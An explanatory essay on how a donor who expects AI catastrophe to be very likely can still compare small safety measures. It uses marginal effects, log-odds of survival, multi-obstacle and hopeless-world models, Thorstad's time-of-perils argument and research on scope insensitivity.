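# How to compare small safety measures when catastrophe seems nearly certain

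## Why does a high forecast of catastrophe make it hard to compare actions?

AI safety is the field of research and policy aimed at keeping advanced artificial intelligence from doing great harm. Many people in the field estimate their p(doom), an informal name for the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. Most measures anyone can take, such as funding a research grant or adding a clause to a law, are small compared with that risk. People who think catastrophe is very likely often find that no such measure changes their forecast, and they can then easily conclude that all of them are equally useless.

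Suppose a donor thinks catastrophe is 95% likely and can afford one of two grants that cost the same. One pays for a year of work on how countries could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty, and the other pays for a series of student workshops. She estimates the risk after each grant and gets 95% both times, so her forecast gives her no reason to prefer either. But suppose the treaty work would lower the risk to 94.9% and the workshops would lower it to 94.999% (the figures are invented). The treaty work would then reduce the risk by a hundred times as much, and she would miss this because both figures round to 95%.

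### The size of the risk and the size of the effect

The donor has combined baseline risk with marginal effect. Baseline risk is the probability of catastrophe if nobody takes the measure in question, and for both grants it is 95%. The marginal effect is the change in that probability that one additional action causes. It is a tenth of a percentage point for the treaty work and a thousandth of a point for the workshops. Only the marginal effects matter to her choice, but she looked at the baseline minus the effect, rounded to a whole number, which removed the difference between the grants.

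Saturation occurs when a person's overall forecast is so close to certain disaster that adding one action no longer visibly moves it. A donor who thinks in whole percentages will overlook any measure worth less than half a point, yet half a percent of eight billion people is 40 million. Rounding would hide the same measures at 50%, but at very high forecasts the conclusion in words doesn't change either. A measure worth two points turns "we probably fail" into "we probably survive" for someone at 51%, but nothing within a donor's reach does that for someone at 95%.

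That sort of multiplication works at any baseline. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, supposes that mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, and gets more than eight million lives saved in expectation, which is the world's population times one chance in a thousand. Gowers, a mathematician himself, professes not to know how worried he ought to be about AI. The sum does not require him to know. (Whether a high baseline makes such a reduction harder to achieve is a separate matter, and depends on the shape of the curve that connects effort with survival.)

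The donor's problem resembles a business planning story that Harford (2026) retells in *The problem with P(doom)*. A big maker of mainframe computers had carefully forecast world demand for computing power in millions of instructions per second, but its planners had not thought seriously about whether people would do that computing on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles. The forecast total could have been exactly right and the company still would not have known what to build.

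### The arithmetic in one place

The table applies the terms that come up most often to the treaty grant, which moves the risk from 95% to 94.9%.

| Term | Meaning | Worked for the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Survival probability (s) | One minus the probability of catastrophe | 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 before the grant, 0.051 after |
| Odds | s/(1 − s) | 0.05/0.95 = 1/19, about 0.053 |
| Log-odds | The logarithm of the odds, here in base 2 | log₂(1/19) ≈ −4.25 |
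| Bit | A doubling of the odds of survival, which is one unit of log-odds in base 2 | From 1/19 to 2/19, which lifts s from 5% to about 9.5% |
| Absolute risk reduction | The fall in risk in percentage points | 95 − 94.9 = 0.1 point |
| Relative risk reduction | The same fall as a share of the baseline risk | 0.1/95 ≈ 0.105% |
| Microdoom | One millionth of absolute probability of existential catastrophe | 0.001/0.000001 = 1,000 microdooms |

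Measured in bits, the treaty grant is worth about 0.03. Some people prefer to keep score this way, and speak of gaining "dignity".

A writer who says a measure "cuts the risk by 0.1%" may mean 0.1 percentage points (an absolute cut) or 0.1% of the existing risk (a relative cut). Gowers's figure of eight million lives is based on the absolute cut. If the baseline risk is 10%, a relative cut of 0.1% is only a hundredth of a percentage point, or about 800,000 lives. At 95%, the two cuts are nearly the same size. The donor can also describe her grant as a 2% improvement in the chance of survival, since it raises s from 5% to 5.1%. That sounds much better than a 0.1% cut in risk, although it is the same grant.

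### What a high baseline does not prove

In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so enormous that paying him has a positive expected value even if the chance he is honest is minute. Most people think paying would be a mistake. Critics sometimes say that supporting AI safety work is the same mistake. A common reply is that it can't be, because p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, is high.

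In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (April 2026), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that both parties are wrong. He imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley says he can make the coin land heads if you give him your wallet. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in a bajillion, and he points out that the coin will decide the fates of ten bajillion people. When you object that this looks like a mugging, he replies that it can't be one, since the chance of hell is 50%.

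That reply shouldn't convince anyone, because the 50% is only the baseline risk. The offer is a mugging because the probability that your wallet makes the difference is tiny, and the stranger has given no reason to think it's higher. So anyone defending AI safety work against this charge has to argue that the work has a decent chance of averting catastrophe, not just that p(doom) is high.

The donor makes the opposite inference, from a high baseline to a negligible effect, and it fails for the same reason. If an asteroid is certain to hit the Earth unless somebody presses a button, and you are standing next to the button, the baseline risk is 100% and your marginal effect is close to 100 percentage points.

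Thornley thinks that the individual's chance is high enough. He says you are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies, and can influence someone who influences someone. This is the weakest part of the post, because it gives no way to tell how likely each link is to pass your influence on. If each of four links has a one in ten chance, the whole chain has one in 10,000. If each has one in a hundred, the chain has one in a hundred million. Both are far above one in a bajillion, but they differ by a factor of ten thousand. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a more useful threshold. It points out that people routinely prevent or insure against risks of one in a million without regarding this as a Pascal's mugging. The optimistic estimate for the chain is a hundred times above that threshold,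 and the pessimistic one is a hundred times below it.

A commenter on Thornley's post said that people who cite a high p(doom) are usually talking about what society or the US government should do, and assume that a government could greatly reduce the risk if it tried. Thornley agreed that the step from "the risk is high" to "we can probably avert it" is safe enough to leave unstated for a government, but far too doubtful for one person. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue at the government level in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the book's website, says that even a 5% chance of killing everybody is far more than one would need to justify shutting down the whole field. This argument can rely on the baseline risk alone because a shutdown would remove most of that risk. It doesn't help a donor choose between two modest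 grants, since neither would do the same.

Another commenter changed the story in the alley so that there are a bajillion costly actions, each adding one chance in a bajillion of heads, which together make heads certain. If you ignored tiny probabilities, you would refuse every action, saving some wallets but leaving everybody in hell. With less fanciful numbers, if 10,000 people each lower the risk by one microdoom, and the effects add up, the total reduction is a full percentage point. This seems to me to refute the idea that an effect is worthless merely because it is small.

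But the donor can't use it to work out how large her own effect is, and the commenter acknowledged that a decision by humanity as a whole differs from one person's decision.

It is also hard to judge what an action can do from a 95% forecast because the figure already includes a guess about how everyone else will behave. One person may arrive at 95% because she thinks a halt to AI development would work but governments will never agree to one. Another may do so because he thinks nobody can control a superhuman AI, whatever governments do. The treaty grant could be valuable if she is right about the obstacle, but much less so if he is right. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* sorts forecasters in roughly this way, by whether they think outside control of AI systems can suffice, rather than by the number alone.

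Soares thinks catastrophe is likely but not inevitable. He believes humanity more likely than not has less than a decade left, and he stopped paying into his retirement account about ten years ago. Yet he says he does all he can to prevent that outcome, Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. Asked what he would do with an unlimited budget, he said he would buy the supply chain for AI chips and stop the deliveries.

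### Who expects catastrophe, and who does not

Public forecasts range from almost zero to almost one. Most of the individual figures below come from two press collections published in September 2026, Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* provides group figures from a poll of people attending a summit on existential risk in February 2026. The lowest numbers come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which reports the views of a standing panel of AI experts and four leading AI models.

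| Who | Probability | Of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", no date given | Axios |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | Extinction through AI, no date given | Shendruk |
| Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety | Over 80% | Extinction through AI, no date given | Shendruk |
| Nate Soares | Over 50% | Humanity does not have another decade | Gioino |
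| 59 AI safety leaders | Median 25%, range 5–95% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* |
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, pioneer of neural networks | 10–20% | "Doom", no date given | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, safety researcher at Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | Shendruk |
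| Four AI models, median | 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 | AI causes the death of at least a tenth of humanity | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Panel of AI experts | 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 | A similar catastrophe | Forecasting Research Institute |

Others decline to give a number. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is not worried about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Marcus (2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*) rejects the prediction of extinction by 2030 but insists that AI already does harm and carries many real risks.

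The rows do not all describe the same event. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is much less severe than extinction, and permanent disempowerment need not kill anyone. One respondent in the survey of safety leaders put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. The organisers also warn that most people who attend such a summit have already decided that the risk deserves their attention, and commenters complained that the guest list favoured one set of views. Even among these respondents, the donor's 95% is at the top of the range, and nine of the 59 (15%) were at 70% or above.

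Shendruk dismisses all such figures as hunches expressed as percentages, and Hinton calls them gut feeling. If they are right, a p(doom) estimate may be off by tens of percentage points, which makes it too imprecise to show a change of a tenth of a point. But the comparison between the grants need not be as unreliable as the estimate, because both grants start from the same baseline.

A conditional forecast, which is a probability given on the assumption that some event happens, comes a little closer to what the donor wants. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly and at 5% if it progresses rapidly. The difference between those two forecasts is the right kind of quantity, but it isn't the effect of any one action. Nobody asked the experts how a given grant or law would change the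 pace of progress, and a world in which AI advances slowly may also be safer for other reasons.

### Three ways to arrive at "nothing I do matters"

When the donor says that neither grant matters, she might be reporting any of three situations, and each calls for a different response.

The treaty work may really have a tiny effect. If it reaches no government, it might lower the risk by only one part in a trillion. Multiplied by eight billion lives, that is less than a hundredth of a life saved in expectation, and if the grant costs as much as a year's salary, she should probably spend the money on something else. She would then be right to feel that the grant is futile, but because of its tiny effect rather than the 95% forecast.

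Or she may know that two grants differ in effect without feeling the difference. She has estimates of a tenth of a percentage point for one and a thousandth for the other, and on reflection she would agree that the first is a hundred times larger. But both make the same impression on her because each is so small next to 95%. More research into the grants won't help, since she already has the information and isn't using it.

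The remaining possibility is that she doesn't know the effect. She might say that the treaty work could lower the risk by a full percentage point, do nothing, or even raise it by provoking a rival country. She could easily mistake this for a tiny effect, because in both cases she looks for a change in her forecast and finds none. But an unknown effect can still be valuable. If there is a one in ten chance that the treaty work lowers the risk by a full point, and otherwise it does nothing, its expected effect is a tenth of a point, the same as the donor would get from a grant certain to lower the risk from 95% to 94.9%.

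## Does a high chance of catastrophe make small actions worth less?

The donor's grants can still be useful if catastrophe is 95% likely, as she forecasts, but they might be worth less than if the chance were 50%. That depends on how safety work changes the chance of survival. A common simplifying assumption is that a given piece of work adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of survival, whatever the starting odds.

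### The logistic success curve

Let s be the probability of survival and x its natural log-odds, so x = ln(s/(1 − s)) = ln s − ln(1 − s). If s rises by a tiny amount ε, ln s rises by about ε/s and −ln(1 − s) rises by about ε/(1 − s). Since 1/s + 1/(1 − s) = 1/(s(1 − s)), x rises by about ε/(s(1 − s)). A small increase d in the log-odds therefore raises the probability of survival by about s(1 − s)d.

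The graph of survival against log-odds is the logistic success curve, which is S-shaped, flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. Its slope at survival probability s is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at the donor's 5%, a little less than a fifth as much. Her treaty grant raises survival from 5% to 5.1%, which raises the log-odds by about 0.021. The same increase in log-odds at 50% would add half a percentage point to survival.

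This shortcut is inaccurate for a shift as large as one bit, because the slope changes along the way. One bit doubles the odds, and converting the doubled odds back to a probability gives an exact gain of s(1 − s)/(1 + s).

| Survival before | Survival after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
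| 80% | 88.9% | 8.9 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

A bit is worth less at 5% survival than at 50%, but by a factor of under four. It also adds about as little for optimists as for pessimists. Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and Hinton's range goes down to 10%. At 10% risk, a bit adds 4.7 percentage points to the chance of survival, hardly more than it adds for the donor at 95% risk.

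Above a 95% chance of catastrophe, the loss in value becomes serious. When the chance of survival, s, is small, one bit adds roughly s, so each tenfold fall in s makes the bit worth ten times less. People who put the chance of catastrophe at 99% and at 99.99% may both say "we're doomed", yet a bit is worth a hundred times more at 99%. Even at 99.99%, though, a bit adds 0.01 percentage points, or 800,000 lives in expectation.

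The value of the donor's grant also depends on how much other people achieve. Starting from 5%, five successive bits raise the chance of survival to 9.5%, 17%, 30%, 46% and 63%. The first bit adds 4.5 percentage points and the fifth adds 17, although both double the odds. So if other people do better than the donor expects, her grant will have been worth more than she calculated from the 5% starting point.

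### When work adds constant log-odds

One way to justify the assumption is to suppose that humanity survives if its alignment research (the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) reaches some quality T. Nobody knows how good the research will be, so suppose its quality follows a logistic distribution with mean m and spread k. The probability of survival is then 1/(1 + e^(−(m − T)/k)), and the log-odds are (m − T)/k.

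Work that raises the mean by one unit therefore adds 1/k to the log-odds, whatever the value of T. An optimist who thinks the problem is easy and a pessimist who thinks it is very hard can agree on this number while disagreeing about whether humanity will survive, provided they agree on k. If the pessimist also thinks that luck matters more, she'll expect less from each unit of research.

The result also depends on the shape of the distribution, and there is no strong reason to think it is logistic. Howes, in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, concludes that the reason for preferring log-odds to other ways of stretching the probability scale is mostly mathematical convenience. If quality instead follows a normal bell curve, whose tails are thinner than the logistic's, a small rise in the mean adds two and a half times as much log-odds at 0.01% survival as at 50%. But the extreme pessimist's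 gain in percentage points is still a thousand times smaller than it would be at 50%. If the tails are fatter than the logistic's, her gain is even smaller.

Some safety work changes how much results vary rather than the average result. If the average falls short of the threshold for survival, more variation gives a better chance of reaching it. Doubling the spread, k, would raise the donor's estimated chance of survival from 5% to 19%, but would lower a 95% estimate to 81%. So a pessimist may have good reason to support a project that makes results more variable, even though an optimist should reject it.

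The threshold picture fits research better than it fits a treaty. Suppose a grant has a probability q of causing a lasting halt to dangerous development, and that a halt makes survival certain. If the chance of survival without the grant is s, the grant adds q(1 − s), because it helps only where humanity would otherwise have died. If q is one in a thousand, the gain is 0.095 points at 5% survival and 0.05 points at 50%. A high baseline risk makes this kind of action worth more, as it did for the person standing next to the asteroid button. The treaty grant would also have almost exactly the effect that the donor assumed.

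### Several obstacles in a row

Survival may require several things to go right. Researchers might have to solve the technical problem, companies to adopt the solution, and governments to stop anyone who ignores it. Suppose there are five such obstacles, and humanity has a 40% chance of passing each one if it has passed the earlier ones. Its overall chance of survival is then 0.4⁵, or about 1.02%.

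Raising one of the five chances to 50% brings the chance of survival to 1.28%, which is 1.25 times what it was but only about a quarter of a percentage point higher. The same work would have added ten points if this obstacle had been the only one. Humanity would get past the other four only 2.6% of the time, so the gain is 2.6% of ten points.

Counting the bits of progress on one obstacle can overstate the progress toward survival. The work adds 0.58 bits to the odds of passing the obstacle it addresses but only 0.33 bits to the odds of survival, because in some of the cases where it helps, humanity fails at another obstacle.

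The donor could still use this model to choose between grants. If ten percentage points cost the same at any obstacle, she should spend on the one with the lowest chance of success. Raising a chance from 10% to 20% doubles the overall chance of survival, while raising one from 80% to 90% multiplies it by only 1.125. Each improvement also adds more to the chance of survival when the other chances are higher. With all five chances at 50%, the chance of survival is about 3%, but with all five at 90% it is 59%.

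Defence in depth is the opposite arrangement, in which the catastrophe has to get through every barrier. Howes describes a version by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg, who divide an extinction into three stages. A disaster has to start, grow to global scale and then kill everyone who is left. Prevention, response and resilience each reduce the probability of one stage. Since the three probabilities multiply, halving any of them halves the risk.

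Halving a 95% risk adds 47.5 percentage points to the chance of survival, compared with five for halving a 10% risk, but it takes more than a modest measure. If three equally weak barriers leave a 95% risk, each fails about 98% of the time. Halving the overall risk by improving one barrier means halving that barrier's failure rate, which takes nearly six bits. A single bit at one barrier adds about 1.6 points. Howes also points out that humanity may face several independent dangers, each with its own barriers, and has to escape all of them.

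### Hopeless worlds and hopeful ones

A forecast of 5% survival may be an average of very different possibilities. Suppose the donor has 90% credence that survival is close to zero whatever anyone does, and 10% credence that it is 50%, which still averages to 5%. Adding one bit in each world adds almost nothing in the first and 16.7 points in the second, so the expected gain is about 1.7 points, compared with 4.5 points in a single world at 5%. The overall odds of survival go from 1/19 to 1/14, an improvement of only about 0.44 bits, even though she added a full bit in both worlds.

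For a small push, the loss is the variance of s between the worlds. The average of s(1 − s) across worlds equals s(1 − s) at the average forecast minus that variance, or 0.0475 − 0.0225 = 0.025 here. A variance can't be negative, so if the overall forecast stays the same, uncertainty between worlds can only make a small push less valuable. In the extreme case, the donor sees a 95% chance that everyone dies regardless and a 5% chance that everyone lives regardless, so the push is worth nothing.

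For someone who starts near zero, doubt about her model makes a bit worth more, because it also raises her overall forecast. Suppose her favourite model of AI development gives humanity a 0.01% chance of survival, but she has 5% credence that the model is wrong and the chance is really 50%. A bit is then worth about 0.84 percentage points to her, compared with 0.01 under the model alone.

Risk can differ greatly between worlds. One entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker, used a model in which an AI catastrophe requires six steps in a row, and its author surveyed 42 people about the probability of each step. Simply combining the answers gave a risk of 18.7%. The author then drew one person's answer for each step at random, multiplied the six together and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of these simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, while roughly one in twenty had a risk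 of 50% or more. A single low answer makes the whole product low, and high answers can't make up for it because no probability exceeds 100%.

The entry's headline figure was a risk of 1.6%, the geometric mean of the simulated odds. The donor shouldn't use that as her forecast, because if she doesn't know which world she is in, her probability of catastrophe is the ordinary average of the risks, which is much higher. The random draws also combine answers from different people, although someone who thinks AI is hard to align may well think it is hard to contain too. Keeping each person's answers together would probably produce more worlds with very high or very low risk.

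Still, the same arithmetic applies to a pessimist's chain of obstacles to survival. If she is very unsure about each obstacle, most of her possible worlds will be nearly hopeless, and a few good ones will account for most of her 5% chance of survival. The contest entry recommended that funders spend much more on finding out whether this is a high-risk or a low-risk world. Finding out could be worthwhile for the donor too, since a bit is worth 16.7 points in one of her two worlds and nothing in the other.

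In *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, Garfinkel distinguishes bumper scenarios, in which humanity is safe no matter what, and waterfall scenarios, in which it is doomed no matter what, from the "tightrope scenarios" in between. He advises people who work on catastrophic risks to mostly assume that they are in a tightrope scenario.

The donor would then compare her grants only in the world where survival is 50%. This is sound as long as both grants work only in that world, because the 10% credence multiplies both effects and cancels out. If she compares a grant with something outside AI safety, such as bed nets against malaria, the credence doesn't cancel, and she has to multiply the grant's effect by 10%.

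She also has to be careful about what counts as a waterfall. Garfinkel draws the boundary according to how strong the protections would need to be, and what is politically possible can change. If nobody can control a superhuman AI, a technical researcher may be in a waterfall scenario while a diplomat who could help stop anyone from building one is still on the tightrope. Garfinkel adds that protections can lower the risk even when they are far from sufficient. His possible examples are unenforced safety standards and moderately reliable tests of AI models.

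### Seventy-five bits from victory

Some pessimists use much more extreme numbers. In 2024 several people argued online about whether humans who survive in other branches of a many-worlds universe could persuade a hostile AI to spare the humans in this one by offering it resources. David Matolcsi, who thought they could, quotes an objection from Nate Soares in his post *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Soares guessed that victory or defeat is already "grossly overdetermined". If humanity is "75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from victory", he said, the surviving branches are so rare that they could hardly offer a single star for the losers.

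Soares was working out what such a trade could achieve. He wasn't giving 2^−75, or about one in 38 sextillion, as his own estimate of the chance of survival. If somebody did believe that figure, one bit would add another chance in 38 sextillion. With eight billion lives at stake, that is less than a trillionth of an expected life saved, and the person would be right to call the bit worthless.

Matolcsi asked why Soares (who posts as So8res) works on AI safety if the outcome is so settled, and suggested that paying for bed nets might be a better use of his time. Soares answered that physics has probably settled the outcome one way or the other, but nobody knows which. He asked whether Matolcsi would give up in a deterministic universe just because the answer was already fixed.

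He was right that determinism is no reason to give up, since people's choices help determine the outcome. He was also right to distinguish the share of future branches in which humanity survives from a person's credence that it will. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the discussion, understood Soares to put the chance of an AI takeover at about 85%, which is far short of 75 bits of certainty.

But that doesn't answer Matolcsi's question. If you think there is an 85% chance that catastrophe is unavoidable and a 15% chance that safety is guaranteed, a small action achieves nothing in either case. Matolcsi supported this point by noting that quantum chance determined that Soares's parents had him rather than another child. So if 50 years of quantum chance can change the probability of success by at most 2^−75, Soares's whole career can't change it by more than that either. This argument seems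 correct, and it applies to anyone who thinks quantum chance can affect the outcome that little over the period in which they hope to change it.

Soares eventually accepted a good part of it. He found the 75-bit claim much more plausible over years than over decades. He also agreed that the outcome is still open in some of the worlds he considers plausible, and said these are the worlds that make his choices meaningful. This is close to Garfinkel's advice, though Soares starts from a much more pessimistic view.

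Even a little doubt is enough to make that advice worth following. If the donor were 99% sure that humanity is 75 bits from victory but gave 1% credence to the chance of victory being 50%, one bit would still add 0.17 percentage points to the overall chance, or about 13 million lives in expectation. To dismiss every small action, she would need to be almost certain that small actions barely affect the outcome, which is a much stronger claim than that the outcome will probably be bad.

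### If the danger never ends

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different problem. An action may make survival more likely, but survival may not be worth much if further dangers lie ahead. In *High risk, low reward* he starts with a simple model, credited to Toby Ord, where every century of human existence has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, that equals the value of four centuries, and at 0.1% it equals the value of nearly a thousand.

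If an action cuts this century's risk, r, by a fraction f, it adds f × r to the chance of getting through the century. Getting through is worth v/r, which is the value of this century plus the expected value of those that follow. The two r's cancel, so the action is worth fv whatever the risk is. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%.

An absolute cut in risk is worth less when the risk is higher. Taking one percentage point off the risk is worth 0.01 × v/r, which is a hundred times less at the 20% per century that Thorstad's pessimist assumes than at 0.2%. If the donor expected a 95% risk in every century, survivors of this one could expect almost no future beyond it, and her 0.1-point cut would be worth about a thousandth of a century. Howes does a similar calculation in years. Permanently halving an annual extinction risk of 50%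 adds two years in expectation, while halving a risk of 1% adds a hundred.

Greater value in later centuries doesn't help the pessimist much, because she doesn't expect humanity to reach them. Thorstad considers a future in which the value of a century grows with the square of time. A 10% relative cut in this century's risk is then worth 4.5v if the risk is 20% per century, but 49,950v if it is 0.2%.

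The best reply, as Thorstad says, is the "time of perils" hypothesis that the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through a dangerous period. The value of reducing risk now depends heavily on how long that period lasts. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century.

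Thorstad compares this to having a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, you have a 64% chance of surviving, and it makes sense to spend heavily on improving your odds. If it lasts a year, you will almost certainly die whatever you do, and you would do better to enjoy the time you have.

The donor's answer changes just as much. If the 95% risk lasts only for this century and then falls to 0.1%, her treaty grant is worth about one century of human existence, a thousand times more than if the danger never ended. If the 95% risk lasts for two centuries, the grant is worth a twentieth of a century.

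There is a reasonable case that AI is a one-time danger, like the weekend, rather than a permanent one. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay replying to Thorstad, distinguishes risks that people run repeatedly, such as nuclear war, from the risk of a single transition. Superintelligent AI may kill everyone when it arrives, but if humanity survives, that particular danger may be over, and a friendly superintelligence might remove the other dangers too. The essay puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. When a reader asked why it shouldn't be 0.5% or 50%, the author called the estimate a subjective judgement. Even at 5%, the treaty grant would be worth about fifty times what it is worth under permanent danger.

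Thorstad's paper sets this argument aside in a footnote, because it raises too many questions about AI to settle there. In the comments on a summary by Riley Harris, one reader objected that AI is the main reason people believe in a time of perils. Another thought it reasonable for a paper to keep to one subject, but came to agree that the point deserved more than a footnote. The omission is a large gap for people who mainly fear AI. But Thorstad raises a fair question for them, which is why they expect the danger to pass if they blame it on powerful new technology and later technology will be more powerful still.

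Other dangers also reduce what a measure against AI can achieve. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) lists ignoring this background risk among the errors that inflate estimates. If something other than AI has an independent 20% chance of destroying humanity this century, a grant that would otherwise add 0.1 points adds only 0.08.

This doesn't reduce the value of saving the eight billion people alive now, few of whom will live into the centuries that Thorstad discounts. If the donor cares mainly about them, her 0.1-point reduction in risk still saves eight million lives in expectation. If she cares about the distant future, a lower value of survival reduces the value of the treaty work and the workshops by the same factor, so the treaty work remains a hundred times better unless one of the grants also lowers the risk in later centuries.

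## How well do people sense differences in the size of a benefit?

Even if the treaty work is a hundred times better than the workshops, the two grants may feel equally good to the donor. Psychologists and economists call it scope insensitivity when people value very different amounts of a good almost equally. Most of the evidence comes from surveys that ask different groups what they would pay for different amounts of the same public benefit.

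### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The best-known example came out of the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. Exxon expected to be billed for harm to wildlife that people cared about but would never see. Economists used surveys to price such harm, so Exxon hired researchers to test whether the surveys worked. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports the results.

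In two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta, 1,205 adults filled out a questionnaire. They read that migrating waterfowl die when they land in ponds of waste oil, that new rules could make the owners cover the ponds with wire nets, and that oil companies would pass the cost on to consumers. Each person then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay per year in higher prices. One group read that the nets would save about 2,000 birds a year, another read 20,000 and a third 200,000.

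The mean answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. The differences between the means were not statistically significant. The mean offer per bird was about four cents in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the third. William Desvousges wrote in 2010 that the result surprised him because he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. In a companion study, people similarly offered no more to limit the damage from all oil spills than from small ones alone.

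The bird survey had a serious flaw, which the economist Richard Carson describes in *Contingent Valuation* (2012). The survey gave both the number of deaths and their share of the 8.5 million waterfowl on the migration route. The three groups read that the ponds killed "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent" of these birds. Someone who cared about the survival of the flock, rather than about each bird, had little reason to pay more in one group than in another. Carson thinks many professional ecologists would have answered the same way.

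The researchers also excluded 29% of the answers, mostly because people gave no number or wrote zero in protest at the question, but other exclusion rules led to the same conclusion. Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Exxon stood to gain if the method looked unreliable, and Carson had led the economic side of the government's damage assessment against Exxon.

### Why a larger number may not feel larger

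One explanation is that people put a value on a mental image. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade suggest that the survey made readers picture an exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in black oil, and that the amount they offered to pay reflected how they felt about it. The picture is the same whether 2,000 or 200,000 birds die.

In *Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004), Hsee and Rottenstreich asked people how much they would donate to save either one panda or four. People offered about the same for one as for four when the pandas were shown in an emotionally vivid form, but significantly more for four when the pandas were shown as dots. Hsee and Rottenstreich conclude that people who judge by feeling distinguish something from nothing but respond little to further increases, while people who calculate take the amount into account.

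People may also be paying for moral satisfaction, as Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch suggested in 1992. Helping a good cause makes them feel that they have done their part, and a small project can give them that feeling just as well as a large one. Kahneman and colleagues cite a survey in which people offered $85 to protect the Alaskan coast from oil spills when that was the only question. Others first named a sum for environmental programmes in general and then divided it among narrower and narrower causes, which left 29 cents for the Alaskan coast, almost 300 times less.

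We would expect this if the $85 was the price of having helped the environment. But seeing the wider category may also have reminded people how many other things they wanted to protect. A comment under the online post *Scope Insensitivity* says it isn't easy to design an experiment that clearly separates moral satisfaction from the mental image.

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, emphasises psychic numbing, the loss of feeling as the number of victims grows. In an example from a British Academy article, a rise in a death toll from 10 to 20 seems huge, but a rise from 1,000 to 1,010 seems trivial, although ten more people die in both cases. In *Valuing life* (2024), Slovic writes that people vigorously protect a life if it is the only one at risk, but that the same life loses its value when it is one of many. Kahneman and colleagues report an extreme laboratory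 example, in which people would pay the same amount to save ten times as many lives.

People may also care more about the share of victims saved than about the number. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) found that people saw a measure saving a fixed number of lives as significantly more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk overall. When asked how many lives a medical treatment must save to deserve a fixed amount of funding, people demanded far more for a disease with more potential victims. Michael Hanemann's repeat of the bird survey, which Carson describes, is consistent with this. This time, payments differed considerably between shoppers who read that 1% of the bird population was affected and those who read that 10% was.

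Numbing and the preference for shares can be hard to tell apart because they can make the same prediction. If the horror people feel follows the logarithm of the death toll N, then saving n lives reduces that horror by ln(N/(N − n)), which depends only on the share saved, n/N.

Numbing and the preference for shares also bear most directly on saturation, because only they give a reason why a high baseline in particular would make both of the donor's grants feel worthless. A cut in extinction risk from 1% to 0.9% removes a tenth of the risk, while her cut from 95% to 94.9% removes about a thousandth. Each saves eight million lives in expectation, but if she responds to the share of risk removed, the cut at 95% will feel about a hundred times smaller. The mental image and moral satisfaction could make her two grants feel alike at any baseline.

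### Some sensitivity is not proportional sensitivity

Carson argues that good surveys usually pass the test that the bird survey failed. He thinks a good survey takes a long time to develop, describes a believable plan and convinces people that their answers could affect what the government does and what they pay. In a 1997 review, he found 30 comparisons between separate groups in which people paid significantly more for the larger benefit. These results refute the claim that surveys always fail the test, but they don't show how often surveys fail it.

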